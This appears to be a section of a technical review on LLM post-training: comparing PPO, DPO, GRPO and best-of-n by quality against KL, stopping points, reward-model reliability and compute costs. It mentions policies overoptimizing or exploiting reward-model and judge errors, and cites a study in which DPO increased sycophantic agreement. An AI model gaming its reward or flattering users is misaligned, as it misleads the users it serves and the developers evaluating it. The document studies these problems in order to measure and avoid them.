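A developer deploys one policy, which is a single point on a curve of quality against KL. How much the choice of method matters therefore depends on where training stops and whether the developer can tell when quality has begun to fall.

### Stopping near the peak

A steep decline at high KL doesn't matter if training stops before it, and the stopping point doesn't have to be exact. The table shows how much of the peak gain remains when training stops at a given multiple of the KL at which the gain peaks. The first row uses the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO. The second uses a quadratic in √KL, which fits results from direct alignment about as well.

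| KL at the stopping point, relative to the peak | Half | Equal | Twice | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO formula | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% |
| Quadratic in √KL | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% |

If these curves are roughly right, a developer who evaluates checkpoints at 2, 8 and 32 nats will have one whose KL is within a factor of two of any peak between 1 and 64 nats. Telling which checkpoint is best is harder because it requires precise measurements of quality. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 256 prompts and about 1 point with 2,000.

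Stopping training early can avoid the decline in performance, but it doesn't raise the peak. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, online training had a higher peak than offline training on all four datasets, so offline training would still have done worse even if stopped at its peak.

### Finding the peak

Developers can track the proxy reward of the policy's own samples throughout PPO training. A drop in this reward is a sign that the optimizer is unstable. The reward can rise while the policy is overoptimizing, so an increase doesn't show that the policy is improving.

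In *Olmo 3*, a report on how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a mild version of this problem. RL on a single kind of task earned higher training rewards than RL on a mixture of tasks but didn't lead to better benchmark scores.

DPO provides even fewer useful signals to monitor, since its loss and implicit accuracy track quality poorly. Researchers still rely on such statistics. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which compares training methods on text-comparison tasks, selects the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares its proposed method with DPO by how accurately each ranks held-out pairs (56.0% for the new method, 52.4% for DPO). Zhang, Zuo and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it doesn't show which policy writes better responses.

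Both methods need an independent evaluation of generated responses. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO's benchmark scores peaked at different amounts of data for different tasks and that further training lowered them. They varied the learning rate and dataset size, then chose among the resulting models using development benchmarks.

A team using DPO could train a reward model only for evaluation. DPO never optimizes that model's score, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit its errors than a PPO policy would. But a reward model trained on the same pairs has the same gaps in its data, so it can't replace a separate judge.

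### With fresh samples and a reliable reward model

If a team can generate responses during training and score them reliably, it should train online. Online IPO beat offline IPO at equal KL, and PPO's win rate in *REBEL* was 9 percentage points above offline DPO's at a KL of about 29 nats. The responses can be slightly old, since refreshing them occasionally recovers much of the benefit of online training.

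Neither PPO nor online DPO is consistently better. PPO is sensitive to its settings, so online DPO is the safer choice for a team with little PPO experience.

A high benchmark score alone does not establish that a reward model is reliable. Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, on either the UltraFeedback dataset or a mixture of datasets. They tested each model with best-of-16 sampling and on RewardBench, which checks whether a model ranks fixed pairs of responses correctly. They then used each model for PPO.

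| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Average score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. Best-of-16 sampling identified the best reward model, but it put the one that produced the second-best policy in last place. The PPO scores span only 1.2 points, so these patterns could be noise. A short PPO run evaluated by an independent judge tests a reward model more directly.

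Reliability also depends on the prompts. With the smaller UltraFeedback reward model, PPO did worse on mathematics when it trained on mathematics prompts instead of UltraFeedback's own. But with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, the best policy raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62%. A team with a small reward model should therefore keep PPO's prompts close to those in the preference data.

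This advice doesn't apply when preference data is scarce, since offline DPO did better than online methods in that case.

### With only a fixed dataset from other models

A team with a fixed dataset can still train online. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* improved an offline DPO policy by adding a round of online training, using a reward model trained only on the original preference pairs. But a reward model trained on other models' responses may score the policy's own responses inaccurately. If a test shows this, or if the team can't generate responses during training, offline DPO with early stopping is the practical choice.

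Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO when the model that wrote them is unavailable, but this makes sense only if those responses are better than the model's existing training data. To train a 7-billion-parameter thinking model, which reasons at length before it answers, Ettinger and colleagues took preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the preferred responses were weaker than the data the model had already trained on.

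The same result suggests that offline DPO can learn from other models' responses if the winner is much better than the loser. When Ettinger and colleagues built a chat model's preference pairs mostly from strong models' responses, DPO did no better than with an older dataset. It improved once they added responses from weaker models and always used the worst response as the loser.

Tang and colleagues found no such benefit from a larger difference in quality. Both findings may be right, because their pairs came from versions of one small policy, while the two Qwen models scored 83.2 and 35.1 on Olmo's benchmarks. A team can test the effect in a short run before building a full dataset.

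Preference pairs that improve benchmark scores can also teach unwanted behaviors. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model showed sycophantic agreement more than twice as often after DPO, and the increase persisted through RL. Training only on pairs with a strong and a weak author led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The evaluation therefore has to test for unwanted behaviors as well as skills.

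Changing DPO's loss is unlikely to help much. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions, and none beat the original. A variant could still limit drift without raising scores. In examples from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), a bounded version stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO and took almost the same time to train, but a few examples aren't enough to show a better trade-off between score and drift.

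HyPO, from Song and colleagues, is a stronger option. It combines DPO with a KL penalty on fresh samples, and it had a higher win rate and lower KL than DPO. It requires generating samples during training but doesn't need a reward model.

### With pairs sampled once from the reference policy

Offline DPO can produce useful gains from response pairs generated by the reference policy. In Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs with such pairs, it achieved 56% of online DPO's gain over the starting model on Math500, 46% on Arena-Hard and 24% on AlpacaEval. These percentages are based on final performance, not performance at equal KL.

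Sampling new pairs from the reference policy is a reasonable alternative to reusing a public dataset if the policy is available and a labeler or reward model can judge its responses. No experiment described so far isolates the benefit at equal KL. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offline DPO's win rate was about 7 points higher with pairs from the reference policy than with the human dataset. But GPT-4o labeled the new pairs and also judged the results, so the improvement may come partly from the labels.

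A team with a fixed sampling budget should consider saving part of it for later, since even a few rounds of sampling may recover much of what offline training loses. If only one round is possible, the team should stop training early, because the preference pairs match the policy less well as it changes.

### When the policy will stay at low KL

A small KL budget limits how much the methods can differ. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference policy can gain at most σ√(2K). Two methods that both do at least as well as the reference can therefore differ by at most half a standard deviation at 0.125 nats and one standard deviation at 0.5 nats. The method that needs fewer resources, usually offline DPO on existing pairs, is then hard to beat.

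The experiments conflict on which method is better in this range. DPO got higher reward at equal KL on movie reviews, but Tang and colleagues generally found that online training did better. DPO had unusually good training pairs in the movie-review experiment, so a team with worse data should expect less from DPO.

Setting β doesn't guarantee low KL, so the team has to measure it. That takes only a few hundred generated responses and no labels.

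If a reward model is available, best-of-n sampling avoids policy training. Best-of-4 has a KL of at most 0.64 nats. With normally distributed rewards and a perfect scorer, it improves the average reward by 1.03 standard deviations, close to the limit of 1.13 at that KL. But every request requires generating four responses, which may take more compute than training if the model has many users.

### What the extra quality costs

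PPO needs extra compute because it generates responses during training and uses two additional models, the reward model and the network that estimates expected scores. GRPO does not use that network, and an automatic answer checker can replace the reward model.

In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, three passes through the training data with DPO took about 32.6 hours on one H100 GPU. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or roughly 5 to 10 times as many GPU-hours.

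*Range-GRPO* (2026) reports that preparing the reward model took 2.6 of one baseline's 19.0 hours. During training, the reward model occupied one GPU while four others trained the policy.

The difference in compute between DPO and RL was larger for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 thinking model. Ettinger and colleagues' DPO learning-rate sweep took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job. If the jobs ran in parallel, each used at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or about $2,300 at the team's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. The initial RL runs lasted about 5 days. The team then continued the best run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000. These figures exclude the cost of generating the DPO pairs.

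Generation used most of the RL compute because responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In the 32-billion-parameter run, 20 machines generated responses and 8 trained the policy, yet the training machines were idle 75% of the time. The difference in compute between RL and DPO should be much smaller for a task with short summaries.

DPO takes little compute mainly because the pairs already exist. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) counted the time to generate and score new images as well as the time to train on them. In the smallest setting, DPO took 2.99 hours on eight A100 GPUs and GRPO took 2.92. A team creating its own pairs can therefore use as much GPU time on DPO as on RL. The researchers deliberately matched these times, so the comparison doesn't show which method reaches a given quality faster.

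RL also takes more engineering. Better software cut the training time of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo thinking model from about 15 days to 6. RL experiments were still so slow and expensive that the team couldn't test every choice of data and algorithm, and it reused the smaller model's data mixture for the larger one. Choosing an algorithm based on small-model results is risky, because *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* found that rankings changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

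A team that must choose between better preference data and PPO should usually get the data first, because the dataset affected results far more than the algorithm did in Ivison and colleagues' experiments.

### What developers do

Two recent open recipes combine the approaches. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing an answer with the correct one. Olmo 3 follows the same sequence. Both recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they don't represent the whole field.

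The thinking version of Olmo 3 was trained with offline DPO on the Qwen pairs, then with a modified GRPO that has no KL penalty. Ettinger and colleagues describe leaving out the penalty as common practice and report that doing so allows larger updates without causing overoptimization or instability.

Only some of their rewards are strictly verifiable. Automatic checks cover mathematics answers, code with test cases, and formatting instructions. But about a fifth of the thinking model's prompts are general chat, and a language model scores those responses. Its score is a proxy that the policy can exploit, just like a learned reward model's.

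The team tested the value of the DPO stage by running 1,000 steps of RL from both the supervised model and the DPO model, each with 7 billion parameters. The supervised model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, RL alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by RL to 74.1. Each figure comes from one evaluation run.

This result supports using DPO to prepare a model for RL. It doesn't show which method degrades more, because the comparison reports benchmark scores without matching KL, and the two stages used different data and rewards. A recipe's popularity doesn't show that either. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Olmo 3, recommended PPO with a large reward model. Costs, available data and the rise of reasoning tasks could all change a recipe without changing the curves of quality against KL.

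### Verifiable rewards without a KL penalty

Experiments at equal KL apply only partly to RL with verifiable rewards. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL. If that also holds with verifiable rewards, removing the penalty lets the policy drift further but doesn't lower the gold score at a given KL, and the developer needs another way to decide when to stop training.

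The peak may come much later, or not at all, when the reward is an accurate check of the final answer. A correct mathematics checker can't overrate a wrong answer because of its style, as a learned reward model can. But the check covers only part of what users want, and other qualities can decline. The table shows Olmo 3 chat models before and after the RL stage, which also had no KL penalty. The larger model is the later 3.1 release.

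| Benchmark | 7B, after DPO | 7B, after RL | 32B, after DPO | 32B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 79.6 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 20.4 | 32.5 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.3 | 40.9 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA (factual knowledge) | 20.7 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

Mathematics scores improved greatly, while chat and factual knowledge scores declined. We can't tell from these scores whether the policy exploited the chat judge, traded one skill for another or drifted in ways no reward covered. In a related experiment, Ettinger and colleagues trained only on precise instructions, and AlpacaEval scores fell as scores on those instructions rose. Training on the full mixture of tasks largely avoided this trade-off.

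KL is also harder to interpret in a pipeline with several stages. RL may start from the DPO model, but the experiments at equal KL measure KL from the supervised model. The KLs of the two stages don't necessarily add. If √KL behaves like a distance and each stage moves the policy 9 nats, the total KL from the supervised model is 36 nats when both stages move in the same direction, 18 when the directions are unrelated, and 0 when RL undoes the DPO stage.

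The benefit of fresh samples is more likely to carry over, since online DPO and GRPO both beat offline DPO on mathematics with an answer checker. The KL at which quality peaks probably won't carry over, because it depends on the errors in the reward. A team that trains without a KL penalty can still record KL from the supervised model at each checkpoint, along with scores on tasks that the reward doesn't cover.
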